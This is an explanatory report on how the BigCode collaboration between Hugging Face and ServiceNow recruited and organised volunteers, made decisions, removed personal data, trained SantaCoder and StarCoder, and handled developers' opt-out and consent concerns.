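# How BigCode organised its volunteers: working groups, decisions and the roles of Hugging Face and ServiceNow

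## What BigCode was and who could join

BigCode was a research collaboration that built open large language models for programming. Its joint leaders were Hugging Face, which runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and ServiceNow, which sells workflow software to businesses. The two companies announced the project in September 2022 and invited researchers worldwide to volunteer. By May 2023 BigCode had more than 600 members and had released StarCoder, a model about as good at coding as the closed commercial model the founders had set out to match.

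That commercial model was OpenAI's Codex, an early code LLM (a large language model trained to write, complete or explain computer code). Outsiders could send requests to it through an online service, under the name code-cushman-001, but they could not download its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that OpenAI also did not release the full training data or its methods for preparing it. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023), it was never entirely clear that code-cushman-001 was the model in OpenAI's paper.

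*Open and responsible development of Large Language Models for code* (Li, 2023) describes the problems this secrecy causes. Researchers who can only query a model cannot study its inner workings or use many of the methods for adapting it. They also cannot check whether the questions in a benchmark were already in the training data. Programmers cannot find out whether a company used their code, and they have no way to withdraw it. Publishing the weights and the data would largely solve these problems. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) adds that even when a company publishes both, outside researchers have usually had no part in guiding the work. A project can fix this only by involving outsiders before the release.

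The idea for BigCode came from Harm de Vries of ServiceNow Research, who raised it with Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face in Utrecht. De Vries had in mind BigScience, the research workshop that produced the multilingual model BLOOM in 2022. The two companies then signed a research collaboration agreement to prepare training data, train models and build an evaluation suite. The first milestones included a plan for engaging the community and a 12-billion-parameter model that would match Codex on HumanEval and APPS, two sets of programming problems. A ServiceNow team also spent several months before the launch collecting and filtering code from GitHub.

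So the volunteers had a place in the plan from the start, but the companies wrote the plan. The target and the first yardsticks existed before any volunteer could comment on them. The planned size had risen by the time the project went public: ServiceNow's *BigCode*, the company's announcement, promised 15 billion parameters. The main dates to the release of StarCoder, most of them from BigCode's *Milestones*, are these:

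| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 September 2022 | Hugging Face and ServiceNow announce BigCode |
| 6 October 2022 | First webinar with the community, on strategy and research goals |
| 27 October 2022 | Release of The Stack, a dataset of public source code (3 terabytes) |
| 15 November 2022 | Launch of a tool for checking whether one's code is in The Stack, and of an opt-out procedure |
| 1 December 2022 | The Stack v1.1, more than twice the size (6.4 terabytes) |
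| 2 December 2022 | Meeting of more than 75 members in New Orleans, alongside the NeurIPS conference |
| 22 December 2022 | Release of SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) |
| 20 March 2023 | The Stack v1.2, with a simpler opt-out |
| 4 May 2023 | Release of StarCoder (15.5 billion parameters) |

The whole run took a little over seven months. Li and colleagues found in their tests that StarCoder matched or outperformed code-cushman-001, so BigCode had met its goal.

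### Who could join

BigCode described its way of working as "open collaboration". *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) defines this as coordinated production by a number of people who draw on a publicly available common resource and release the results back to it. The definition doesn't specify who may take part. BigCode's *The Mission* uses the term in a similar sense, for developing datasets, models and experiments together and releasing them to the community. In practice, BigCode put out a public call for researchers, asked them to apply, let those admitted move freely between groups, and published results for everybody else.

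According to BigCode's *How to join?*, applicants needed a professional research background and time to commit to the project. They were also expected "in general" to belong to an academic or industrial research organisation and to work on the technical, ethical or legal aspects of code LLMs. In its announcement, ServiceNow specified a professional *AI* research background. Read strictly, this would have excluded many of the lawyers and ethicists the company also seemed to want.

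Applying to join BigCode meant asking for access to its workspace on Slack, a workplace chat service. According to BigCode's *Organization*, all internal communication took place there. People without access could read the code on GitHub, watch the webinars and, from late November 2022, follow live charts of the first training runs, but they could not follow members' debates about what to do next.

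New members had to follow a code of conduct. The AI Alliance, which later adapted the code, traces it to the Contributor Covenant, a standard set of rules for behaviour in open-source projects.

They also had to understand the terms on which they gave their work, which BigCode's *How we manage IP* lays down by type:

- Code came in and went out under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, meaning one that allows reuse with few conditions.
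- Documentation, a category that included blog posts and academic papers, came in and went out under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone reuse a text if they credit its authors.
- Models went out under OpenRAIL, a family of licences that allow free use and sharing but forbid listed harmful uses, such as generating malware.

A member who disliked these terms could ask for an exception. BigCode's general policy was to put work under a non-permissive licence in a separate repository, outside the project's GitHub organisation.

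Apache 2.0 let anyone use a volunteer's training script for any purpose, but the model trained with that script came with restrictions on its use. In its press release for StarCoder, ServiceNow (2023) contrasted the model's licence with traditional open-source software. BigCode's promise to release everything under "permissive licenses" therefore applied only loosely to the models.

BigCode's entry conditions were its bigger departure from open source. An ordinary open-source project considers contributions from anyone. EleutherAI, a grassroots group formed in 2020 to build a public replica of OpenAI's GPT-3, ran AI research in much the same way. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe a chat server that anyone could join, with no formal membership and almost every channel open to all. They liken this to the development of Linux. They also report, anecdotally, that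 people with little background in computer science and no research experience became core contributors or led projects within weeks.

BigCode's rules did not allow for that kind of career, because newcomers had to show a research background before they could show ability. Such screening could help, since Phang and colleagues also describe volunteers who drifted away, delivered late or did not deliver at all. BigCode also required applicants to commit time, which seems meant to prevent the same problem, though a promise does little to ensure that someone will do the work.

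A skilled hobbyist with ten years of work on open-source compilers, but no publications and no post at a university or laboratory, would probably not have been turned away for lacking an affiliation, because BigCode only expected one "in general". The SantaCoder report lists seven of its 41 authors as "Independent", and the StarCoder paper lists five of its 67. These independent authors were not necessarily amateurs, since one of the five had appeared in the earlier report under Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, an industrial research laboratory. The hobbyist's main obstacle would have been the professional research background, which BigCode asked for without qualification. It is harder to judge how strictly the organisers applied this criterion, since Hughes and colleagues give no count of refused applications.

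A hobbyist who couldn't join the Slack workspace could still download the models, adapt them and build on the code. Linåker and colleagues interviewed developers from 14 open language model projects and found that participation tends to be selective in the early stages and to broaden after release. BigCode, which was not in their sample, fits this pattern only partly. Most open models come from teams that collaborate very little with outsiders before release, whereas BigCode admitted hundreds of outsiders while the work was still under way.

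BigCode invited subject-matter experts into particular discussions throughout the project, and still encourages them to take part where they can contribute actively to its goals. A lawyer who specialises in software licences but has never worked in research would, like the hobbyist, fail the written conditions. She would have entered by invitation, without the formal application that researchers made. It is less clear whether she would have had the same say in a group's decisions as a member, because Hughes and colleagues mention guests only as taking part in "certain discussions". The project therefore held applicants to the research requirement but made exceptions for experts it wanted. That was sensible for a project with hard legal questions to settle, but it left insiders to choose the exceptions.

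### How many joined, and from where

The best count, from Hughes and colleagues, is 675 participants on 4 May 2023, of whom 629 were members from the research community, including staff of the host companies. The participants came from 62 countries. Hughes and colleagues explain that the chat channels had more people than had formally applied because some had joined as invited guests, so the difference of 46 is probably a rough count of those guests.

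Other figures differ, mostly because of their dates. Li and colleagues wrote of "more than 600 members" in May 2023. Li's slides, which also cover models released after StarCoder, give more than 500 participants and more than 30 countries, probably from an older count. In 2024, ServiceNow's *BigCode, from research to product* put the membership at more than 1,200, again across 62 countries. Membership had nearly doubled by then, and some of the new members probably came from countries not already represented, so the company may well have updated the membership figure but not the number of countries.

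All of these figures are counts of people admitted, so they are a poor measure of how much work anyone did. The StarCoder paper has about one author for every nine members, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the time people gave varied widely.

In May 2023, the countries with the most participants were the United States (222), India (60), the United Kingdom (36), Canada (35) and Germany (30). Together they accounted for 383 people, well over half of the total, and the United States alone for about a third. That left at most 292 people for the other 57 countries, or about five each. No country in Africa, Latin America or East Asia, including China, can have had more than 30 participants, since none was in the top five. In many of BigCode's discussions, a large share of those present must have been North American.

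The entry rules restricted membership by research background as well as nationality. The code in The Stack came from software developers at large, most of whom are not researchers. A developer could join BigCode only by qualifying as a researcher or being invited as a guest.

### Working groups and task forces

Members could join any working group or task force that interested them. A working group was a standing group responsible for one area of the project. Ben Allal and colleagues list dataset collection, training methods, evaluation and ethical practice among these areas. A task force was a narrower group formed for one job. The PII task force, for example, dealt with personally identifiable information in the training data, such as names and email addresses. BigCode also counted passwords and secret keys as PII. The rules for joining or leading were the same for working groups and task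 forces.

A planning chart that BigCode used in the autumn of 2023, some months after StarCoder, gives an idea of how the groups kept track of their work. It drew each area's tasks from that area's own GitHub repository and gave each task a leader, a start date, a deadline and a status. One possible status was "high priority - help needed", which was useful because people chose their own work. The program behind the chart lists six areas: datasets, training, evaluation, inference (running a finished model), legal matters and demonstrations. By that autumn its author had switched off all but the first two, so the list of active areas could shrink, at least for planning purposes.

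In May 2023, BigCode's Slack workspace had 48 channels: 3 for the steering committee, 7 for working groups, 25 for task forces and 13 for the general community. One busy task force may have used several channels. Still, more than half of the channels belonged to task forces, which suggests that much of the members' discussion was about specific jobs. That suits volunteers, who can more easily take on one bounded task than share the work of a whole field.

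Members could also propose new working groups or task forces, and BigCode encouraged them to take a leading role in the groups they proposed. For example, a member might want to measure how often a code LLM suggests insecure code, if no existing group covered the question. To start a group, she needed approval from the steering committee, which managed the project and was led by one person from each host company. BigCode required this approval before the group existed, whereas EleutherAI members ran first experiments and recruited collaborators, then asked for shared computing power once their project had taken shape. If her proposal failed, she could still join the evaluation group and try to persuade its members to take up the question.

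## What the working groups and task forces did

BigCode's publications name five working groups: dataset, evaluation, training, inference, and legal, ethics and governance. BigCode's guide for newcomers, which predates the release of The Stack, listed Slack channels for the first four and sent people with legal or ethical interests to the dataset channel. A separate legal group, which *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) mentions by name, existed by late October 2022. In May 2023 Slack had seven working-group channels, so there may have been two more groups, or some groups may have had more than one channel.

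The best record of who did what is the contribution statement for SantaCoder, in which Ben Allal and colleagues list names under eight areas. Matching those names to the authors' affiliations gives these counts:

| Area | Staff of the host companies | Outside contributors |
|---|---|---|
| PII redaction | 3 | 12 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 6 |
| Tokenizer (splits text into units for the model) | 2 | 4 |
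| Model licence | 5 | 5 |
| Dataset | 4 | 3 |
| Opt-out | 5 | 3 |
| Inference | 4 | 2 |
| Training and architecture | 7 | 3 |

Outsiders made up 29 of the 41 authors, and 23 of those 29 worked in a single area. Of the project's two leaders, Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face appears under all eight headings and Harm de Vries of ServiceNow under seven. The only outsider with a comparable spread was Christopher Akiki, a researcher in Leipzig, who appears under five. The list suggests that volunteers mostly took on one job each while a few people, mainly employees, connected the jobs, though it doesn't show how many hours anyone worked.

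### Data and licences

The dataset group started with data ServiceNow had already gathered. Between November 2021 and June 2022, the company's team downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories. It found no licence in more than 80% of them. Across 30 popular programming languages, keeping only permissively licensed code left about a tenth of the data.

Deciding which licences counted as permissive was a job for people with legal knowledge, and the first list mistakenly included three weak copyleft licences (MPL, EPL and LGPL) among the 18 accepted for version 1.0 of The Stack, according to BigCode's *Datasets*. A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms, and a weak one limits this duty to the original files or library. Kocetkov and colleagues learned of the mistake after finishing their experiments. They removed the code under these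 licences from the dataset but did not rerun the experiments, because it made up less than 0.5% of the Python data.

Version 1.1 dropped the three licences and accepted 193 in all. Hughes and colleagues credit "the legal tech community" with identifying the 193. Kocetkov and colleagues say, more specifically, that they relied on the Blue Oak Council, which publishes a list of permissive licences. The volunteers may have recommended or checked that list, but either would have been much less work than reviewing 193 licences from scratch.

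The longer list added less code than the dataset's growth from 3 to 6.4 terabytes would imply. ServiceNow mentions that growth together with the legal community's help, but version 1.1 also expanded from 30 programming languages to 358. In the original 30, the permissively licensed data grew only from 3,136 to 3,373 gigabytes, or about 8%, so most of the growth must have come from the added languages.

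Hughes and colleagues are also wrong that BigCode excluded licences with an attribution clause. They write that it did so because nobody could guarantee that a model's users would credit the programmers whose code it reproduced. The 193 licences BigCode kept include MIT, Apache 2.0 and several BSD licences, all of which require copies to keep the author's copyright notice. They also include CC BY 4.0, whose main condition is credit, and the Attribution Assurance License. Hughes and colleagues themselves report that anyone downloading The Stack must agree to honour attribution clauses, which implies that some of the licences have them.

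An actual ban on attribution clauses would have removed most of the dataset. Among the most common permissive licences in the collected repositories, the two that don't require credit (Unlicense and CC0) covered about 0.7 million repositories, while the rest covered about 18 million. The Turing Way, a handbook on reproducible research, repeats the error in a case study of BigCode.

BigCode left attribution to the model's users and gave them tools for it. One tool quickly checks whether a stretch of at least 50 characters of generated code also occurs in StarCoder's training data. Another searches for the file the code came from. The quick check uses a method that Marc Marone of Johns Hopkins University, one of StarCoder's outside authors, had published with a colleague.

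The legal work also produced the model licence, OpenRAIL-M. It lists forbidden uses, and anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same or similar restrictions on the next user. They must also keep the model's documentation or supply something as good. BigCode released SantaCoder under version 0.1 of the licence. For StarCoder, the drafters prepared version 1.0, which Li and colleagues describe as more commercially viable. BigCode published the licence text under CC BY 4.0, so other projects can adopt or change it.

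The legal group also decided not to release a separate dataset of the malicious code it had identified in The Stack, although security researchers might have used it. A scanner on Hugging Face's platform had flagged 654 files as unsafe, and members helped to remove them before version 1.2.

Much of the other data work consisted of inspecting files. Eighteen members looked through samples from 300 file extensions, with instructions to check 50 to 100 files and judge whether they looked like normal code written by people. As a result, BigCode excluded 36 extensions from StarCoder's training data and turned off a long-line filter for another 27. Members also debated whether to give some programming languages extra weight. The project mostly kept the languages' natural proportions, partly because the popular languages had the most code and the most users.

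Not all of the dataset group's work was used in a model. BigCode had asked newcomers to suggest sources beyond GitHub for a catalogue of code datasets, but StarCoder's training data came entirely from GitHub.

### Removing personal information

A code LLM can reproduce an email address or a working password from its training data. Volunteers first worked on preventing this, then staff and paid workers took over. BigCode documented each stage in enough detail for others to check the results.

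Twelve members first labelled personally identifiable information in 400 files, with one annotator per file, and a single member then checked all the labels. Next, the community wrote regular expressions (search patterns) to find email and IP addresses, and adapted an existing tool to find secret keys. Members refined these rules by checking them against the labelled files. They left names, usernames and passwords for later.

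Two measures show how well such rules work. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are PII, and recall is the share of the real PII that the rules flag. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Low precision or low recall pulls the score down. On the 400 files, precision and recall were both above 90% for email addresses and above 80% for IP addresses. For keys, precision was almost 80%, but recall was only slightly above 50%. The rules changed about 3.3 million files before SantaCoder's training, but probably left close to half of the keys in place.

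Even that result made the tool look better than it was, because the 400 files contained only 34 keys. When Li and colleagues tested the same tool on a much larger sample, its precision for keys fell below 4%, meaning that nearly everything it flagged as a key was something else. They attributed this partly to the many false alarms in programming languages such as Go and C#. SantaCoder covered only Python, Java and JavaScript, so false alarms may have affected it less.

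For StarCoder, BigCode decided to train a detector, which needed many more labelled examples. Any delay in the labelling would have delayed the whole project, and a dozen volunteers were unlikely to finish it in time. The organisers considered annotation firms with salaried employees, but most of the providers they reviewed would not give enough information or guarantees about pay. They chose Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, where 1,399 workers in 35 countries labelled 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. Hugging Face paid the workers $39,000 in total, and Toloka waived its fees.

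The hourly rate was $7.30, just above the US federal minimum wage. Only people in countries where $7.30 bought at least as much as $16.50 did in the United States could take part. At the time, $16.50 was the highest state minimum wage. On average, a worker spent 3.1 hours and earned about $27, or roughly $8.70 an hour.

This rule was more careful than paying the local minimum wage, and it protected the workers' purchasing power. It also kept the work in cheaper countries, such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines. The same hours at $16.50 would have cost about $72,000. The StarCoder paper gives the number of crowd workers and their countries but does not name them, whereas the SantaCoder paper lists the volunteers who worked on PII as authors.

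BigCode used the labels to train a detector called StarPII. According to Hughes and colleagues it "achieves 90% F1 score", but the results by type, from Li and colleagues, vary a great deal:

| Type of PII | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| IP addresses | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 86% | 97% | 92% |
| Passwords | 71% | 96% | 82% |
| Keys | 62% | 81% | 70% |
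| Usernames | 52% | 75% | 61% |

Only three of the six types reach 90%. An average weighted by the number of items of each type in the test set comes to about 91%, which may be where the figure came from. Email addresses and names dominate that average. Keys and passwords, which could let a stranger into somebody's account, make up only about 6% of the items, and the detector missed about one key in five. It still did far better on keys than the volunteers' rules, whose F1 score for keys on the same test was 7%.

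The team did not use the detector for usernames in code because it performed too poorly on them. Before running the detector over StarCoder's training data, the team also added rules to reduce false alarms, such as ignoring supposed keys shorter than nine characters.

Hughes and colleagues also write that the detector was "trained on 22,950 secrets". Crowd workers labelled that many items, but the total includes items in categories the team dropped and in files it kept back for testing. The training files contained about 12,400 labelled items. Many were not secrets in the ordinary sense, since programmers often put their names and email addresses in licence notices on purpose.

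Staff and members also trained two models on the volunteers' 400 files and used them to label another 18,000 files automatically. Training StarPII on these automatic labels before the crowd workers' labels raised its F1 score for keys from 57% to 70%. BigCode reused StarPII for its next model after StarCoder (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024), and IBM applied it to its own training data (*Granite Code Models*, 2024).

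### Evaluation

The evaluation group built a shared program, the Code LM Evaluation Harness, to test code LLMs in a uniform way. For a typical task, the harness gives a model a programming problem, collects its answers and runs them in a sealed-off environment against tests that correct code should pass. A common score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@100 counts a problem as solved if at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds.

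Volunteers could easily divide up the work on the harness, because each new task was a fairly self-contained piece of programming and a mistake in one would not have spoiled the others. BigCode's guide for newcomers listed three open jobs: suggesting tasks, adding the selected ones, and designing prompts for tasks where the model first sees a few worked examples.

The SantaCoder paper credits the harness to three people, all at Hugging Face. By the time of StarCoder, the credits also included Logesh Kumar Umapathi of Saama, which makes software for drug trials, and Ben Lipkin of MIT.

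Outside academics also brought benchmarks they had already made. Arjun Guha, Yangtian Zi and Carolyn Jane Anderson, whom the SantaCoder statement lists under evaluation, helped create MultiPL-E. It translates two sets of Python problems into 18 other programming languages, so it suited a model meant to handle many languages. SantaCoder's main results come from it. Letting people test a model on their own benchmark carries some risk, but MultiPL-E was already public and other researchers could rerun the tests.

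By May 2023 the evaluation had gone far beyond the two benchmarks in the companies' original plan. It covered data science problems, social bias, toxic language and security, among other things. In one security test of StarCoderBase, the general model that BigCode trained further on Python to make StarCoder, about 40% of valid completions contained a weakness, compared with 43% for a much larger OpenAI model. The project deserves credit for publishing such unflattering results.

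### Training and inference

The training group first tested which design choices were worth using in a large model. It ran trials on models of 1.1 billion parameters, each taking 3.1 days on 96 of ServiceNow's graphics processors. The group changed one thing at a time and compared the result with a baseline.

Two trials concerned the model's design. One tested multi-query attention, in which a model's attention heads (the parts that look back over earlier text) share one set of stored information instead of each keeping their own. This saves memory and can help the model write code faster, especially when it serves many requests at once.

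The inference group had implemented the method and found a speed-up of only about 25%, although others had reported speed-ups of up to tenfold. In the trials, a model with ordinary attention scored 1 to 4 percentage points higher on HumanEval at pass@100, but it also had slightly more parameters, so the comparison was not quite fair. Ben Allal and colleagues judged that the extra speed was probably worth the small loss in quality, and BigCode kept the method.

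The other design trial tested infilling, where a model learns to complete a gap using the code on both sides of it. Earlier research had suggested that this training did not make models worse at ordinary code writing. In BigCode's trial, HumanEval scores dropped by 2 to 4 points, but BigCode kept infilling as well because programmers often edit the middle of a file.

Four more trials tested ways of filtering the data. Surprisingly, training only on projects with at least five GitHub stars lowered pass@100 scores by 3 to 6 points. Users give stars to projects they like, and other researchers had treated them as a sign of quality. The filter removed over 60% of the data, but the scores fell behind early in training, when a shortage of data would have had little effect. Stricter removal of near-duplicate files and a filter based on the proportion of comments gave small gains, and SantaCoder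 used both.

SantaCoder was therefore both a product and a trial run for StarCoder. The larger model reused its basic architecture, tokenizer design and method for removing near-duplicates. BigCode then scaled up from three programming languages to more than 80, and from 236 billion tokens (the units of text a model reads) to a trillion. The main run lasted 24 days, and Li, one of the engineers, called it "smooth sailing". A failed run at that size would have been very expensive, so the trial was probably well worth its cost.

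The training group adapted its software to use ALiBi, a way of representing the position of words that helps a model handle longer texts, but SantaCoder and StarCoder both used a different method. In April 2023 de Vries published an analysis, inspired by debates in the group, of how much extra computing it takes to train a smaller model to the level of a larger one.

Volunteers had their smallest share in training and architecture, where seven of the ten people listed for SantaCoder worked for the host companies. The other three were Daniel Fried of Carnegie Mellon University, Hailey Schoelkopf of EleutherAI and Qian Liu of Sea AI Lab. Fried had helped create InCoder, an earlier open code LLM, and lessons from it shaped SantaCoder's tokenizer.

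BigCode had asked for people with experience of training large models across many machines, which few volunteers would have had. Training is also harder to divide among volunteers than labelling or evaluation, because a single error can ruin a run that occupies a whole cluster.

The number of outsiders who worked on StarCoder's training is less clear. About two thirds of the paper's 67 authors came from outside the host companies, but Li and colleagues give their affiliations without saying who did what.

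## Who decided, who paid and what say outside developers had

BigCode expected its groups to settle most questions by discussion. If members could not agree, the question went to the lead of the working group, who organised a further discussion. If that failed too, the steering committee asked for more input and broke the tie, a step BigCode calls "a last resort".

Harm de Vries of ServiceNow and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the committee. A core team supported them: Raymond Li, Denis Kocetkov and Sean Hughes of ServiceNow, and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, Loubna Ben Allal and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. Yacine Jernite, Armel Randy and Joel Lamy-Poirier joined the team later. Each of the eleven worked for one of the two host companies. Each company had one leader, so neither company could outvote the other, but Hughes and colleagues do not explain what would have happened if the leaders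 disagreed.

The committee also set the research strategy and publication goals, oversaw all the groups and approved new ones, so it had a say in what the groups worked on as well as in settling their disputes.

### How open the governance was

BigCode used "open governance" to mean that any member could join any group and take part in its decisions. In its mission statement, BigCode acknowledged the companies' support with hosting and computing but said that "all technical governance takes place within working groups and task forces". Looking back in 2024, ServiceNow described a structure "with the committee making the final decisions" and said this was an advantage because it streamlined the process.

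The two descriptions are consistent if the groups made the everyday technical choices and the committee decided only what the groups could not. Much of the work probably happened this way. For example, members inspected the file types, and the project dropped the ones they found unsuitable.

The companies set the size of the main model and the aim of matching Codex before any working group existed, so the groups did not make all the technical decisions. Both leaders also worked in almost every area of SantaCoder, so a volunteer arguing with one of them was often arguing with someone who would help break the tie.

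There is no public record of a disagreement reaching the committee. The groups may have settled everything themselves, but they held their discussions on a closed Slack workspace, so outsiders might not have heard of a dispute. Hughes and colleagues do not explain how a group would know it was deadlocked, or say whether members ever voted.

Linåker and colleagues describe a spectrum of open-source projects, from those the community collectively owns and governs to those a single company controls while accepting outside contributions. BigCode was closer to the company end, with two companies sharing control. Volunteers could influence how the project did things but had much less say in its goals.

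### What the companies supplied and gained

Hughes and colleagues list the main contributions:

| | ServiceNow | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collected 5.28 billion files and filtered them | Hosted the datasets |
| Training SantaCoder | 96 V100 processors | |
| Training StarCoder | | 512 A100 processors |
| Labelling personal information | | $39,000 for crowd workers |
| New Orleans meeting | About $6,000 for the venue and hospitality | Stickers and T-shirts |

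The V100 and A100 are Nvidia graphics processors, and the A100 is newer and faster. Training StarCoderBase took 320,256 processor-hours. Neither company published a price, but at an assumed $1 an hour the training would have cost about $320,000, eight times what Hugging Face paid the crowd workers.

SantaCoder used far less computing time. Hughes and colleagues give 14,284 processor-hours, which matches the final run alone. The baseline and six trials before it would add about 50,000 hours if each took the standard 3.1 days that Ben Allal and colleagues report. That would make ServiceNow's share of the computing several times larger than the published figure, though still much smaller than Hugging Face's.

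When the companies announced BigCode, they planned to train the large model on ServiceNow's cluster, but they eventually used Hugging Face's. Hughes and colleagues record this change but don't explain it. Having two sponsors may have helped, since a project with only one cluster might have had to wait or settle for a smaller model.

The change also increased carbon emissions. ServiceNow had trained SantaCoder in Montreal, while Hugging Face's cluster was in an Amazon data centre region in the western United States, where each unit of electricity caused about five times the emissions. Training StarCoderBase emitted about 16.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Using the same amount of electricity in Montreal would have emitted about 3 tonnes.

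By 2024 ServiceNow had adapted three models from BigCode's StarCoder family for Now Assist, the generative AI features of its commercial platform. One summarises support cases and chats, one writes scripts from a description, and one helps to build workflows. According to ServiceNow, the script and workflow models raised its own developers' productivity and "speed of innovation" by 52%, but the company does not explain how it measured either. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* repeats the figure but attributes it to ServiceNow, so the paper is not independent support.

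Other companies could use StarCoder too. VMware adapted it to its preferred coding style, and Sourcegraph, which makes a coding assistant, reported that users accepted 30% of its completions. ServiceNow's main advantage over them was probably that its staff had helped build the model and knew it well. Hugging Face's gains are harder to measure. Its platform hosted The Stack, which had 50,200 downloads by 3 May 2023, and a popular dataset presumably brings in users.

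### How much time volunteers gave

Hughes and colleagues estimate that staff of the host companies put in the equivalent of six full-time employees for the duration of the project. They could not measure the volunteers' time, but estimate that it was at least as much. From the announcement to StarCoder's release, BigCode ran for a little over seven months:

6 full-time workers × 7.2 months ≈ 43 person-months

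At 21 working days a month, this is about 900 days, or an average of roughly a day and a half for each of the 629 members.

This assumes that "the duration of the project" began with the announcement, although ServiceNow's team had started earlier. The 629 members include some of the companies' own staff, and many people must have joined partway through. Above all, 43 person-months is a minimum, and the volunteers may have given much more.

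Contributions also varied widely around the average. If the StarCoder paper's 45 or so outside authors had done all of this minimum amount of work, each would have given about 20 days, or a month of full-time work. The real distribution was probably somewhere between that and an equal split, with a small group working for weeks and several hundred people mostly reading along.

Even at the minimum, volunteers doubled the labour available to the project, and the host companies did not have to pay them. Many were presumably paid by a university or another company at the time. In return for their work, volunteers got experience, contacts and, in some cases, authorship. Hugging Face also sent a T-shirt to each contributor named on the research paper.

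### The opt-out

BigCode's open governance covered only its members. Most of the programmers whose code was in The Stack were not members, so they had no vote on which licences to accept or whether to ask for permission. BigCode offered them a way to withdraw their code instead.

Under the first removal procedure, as Kocetkov and colleagues describe it, a developer filled in a form with a GitHub username and email address, waited for an invitation to a private repository, and posted a request there to prove ownership of the account. BigCode then marked all of the developer's public repositories for removal, and the developer could not exempt any of them.

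In March 2023, BigCode announced a simpler version:

1. The developer looks up a GitHub username in "Am I in The Stack?", a web tool that shows which of that user's repositories are in the dataset.
2. If there are any, the tool provides a link that drafts a removal request on GitHub.
3. The developer selects all or some of the repositories, adds commits (saved changes) and discussion posts if desired, and submits the request.
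4. BigCode checks that the account making the request owns the repositories.
5. The request joins a queue. BigCode leaves the code out of the next version and keeps a record so that it does not return later.

People who download The Stack must agree to use the most recent permitted version. Without this rule, a removal would affect only new downloads. A drawback of the simpler procedure is that anyone can read the requests, which the first procedure kept in a private repository.

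BigCode had removed the code of 44 people by the time it prepared StarCoder's training data. They had presumably used the laborious opt-out procedure, because the cut-off for that version of the dataset was 9 February 2023, more than five weeks before BigCode announced the simpler one. Developers who heard about the opt-out in March could remove their code from later versions, but BigCode would still train StarCoder on it.

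Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to remove particular code from a model after training. They also acknowledge that an author's request doesn't apply to copies of a file that other people have legally made in their own repositories.

The procedure also depends on GitHub accounts, as *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) points out, and it leaves the decision to the repository's owner. Many open-source projects have hundreds of contributors who do not own the repository. In a 2026 forum thread, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to NixOS, a version of Linux, wanted to withdraw contributions to the project but had no authority to act for the organisation. Others replied that the project's MIT licence already allowed such use, or that removal would achieve little now that companies had trained their models. One participant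 offered to put the question to the NixOS steering committee.

### How many developers opted out

BigCode had received its first nine requests by the end of October 2022, covering 299 repositories. Of these, 161 were already absent from The Stack because they lacked a permissive licence, so BigCode had only 138 to remove. For StarCoder2, the next generation of models, BigCode set a cut-off of 20 November 2023 and removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations.

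These numbers are tiny for a dataset drawn from millions of repositories, but they are weak evidence that developers agreed. Developers had to know about The Stack before they could object to it, and BigCode relied heavily on Twitter to publicise it.

Opt-out requests later became much more common. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats*, an undated count, lists 1,664 posts in BigCode's current opt-out repository. A commenter in *Opt-out form*, a discussion on Hugging Face's site, put the number at over 1,700. Some people may have posted more than once, but most requests probably came after the StarCoder2 cut-off.

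The same commenter thought that BigCode had not acted on even the earliest requests. This is hard to tell from GitHub alone, since BigCode could remove code without closing the request. One developer, arborelia, reported in *Legal issue(s)* that BigCode's tool showed the code as removed from version 2.1 of The Stack. However, Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, and BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on that older version.

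BigCode planned to update its dataset, The Stack, every three months, but warned that the schedule might change. It kept roughly to this pace until March 2023, the date of the last entry in its release notes for the first generation. The second generation did not appear until 2024.

Hugging Face's own code team released a third generation in 2026. Hugging Face promises to apply new opt-outs before each patch release, but its release notes list only the initial version, 3.0, so developers who asked to opt out after that release are still waiting for a version without their code.

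### The dispute over consent

Between January and March 2023, BigCode members consulted 50 people outside the project through interviews and workshops. They approached staff at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the community behind The Turing Way. They also held two open workshops, one at the Mozilla Festival. Most participants felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code. All the participants liked the tool, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out.

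ServiceNow wrote that these results reinforced its commitment to the approach, but they offered little reason for reassurance. Many participants came from organisations close to the project, and Jennifer Ding, who co-wrote the Governance Card, worked at the Turing Institute. People who attend a workshop on data rights might be more critical than most, so the bias did not necessarily all favour the project. But BigCode had already chosen to combine permissive licences with an opt-out, so the participants were commenting on a finished design.

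Some of the people who opted out wanted BigCode to ask first, and some thought it unfair to use their code without payment. Others worried that someone might trace a model's faulty output back to them and hold them liable. A few had other reasons, such as thinking their code was too poor to learn from.

*What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 32 practitioners, including six who had asked BigCode to remove their code. These six stressed opt-in consent, where a project uses only the code of people who have agreed. They had already objected to The Stack, so they are no more representative than the 50 people BigCode consulted. Xu and colleagues accept that asking everyone individually is impractical for datasets of this size.

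BigCode cited open-source licences to justify training on developers' code without asking them. Hughes and colleagues argue that developers who attach such a licence usually want others to reuse their code. Many chose their licences before code LLMs existed, so BigCode added the opt-out for those who objected to this new use. Critics reply that permission to reuse code under certain conditions, such as keeping the author's name on it, is not consent to train a model whose output may not meet them.

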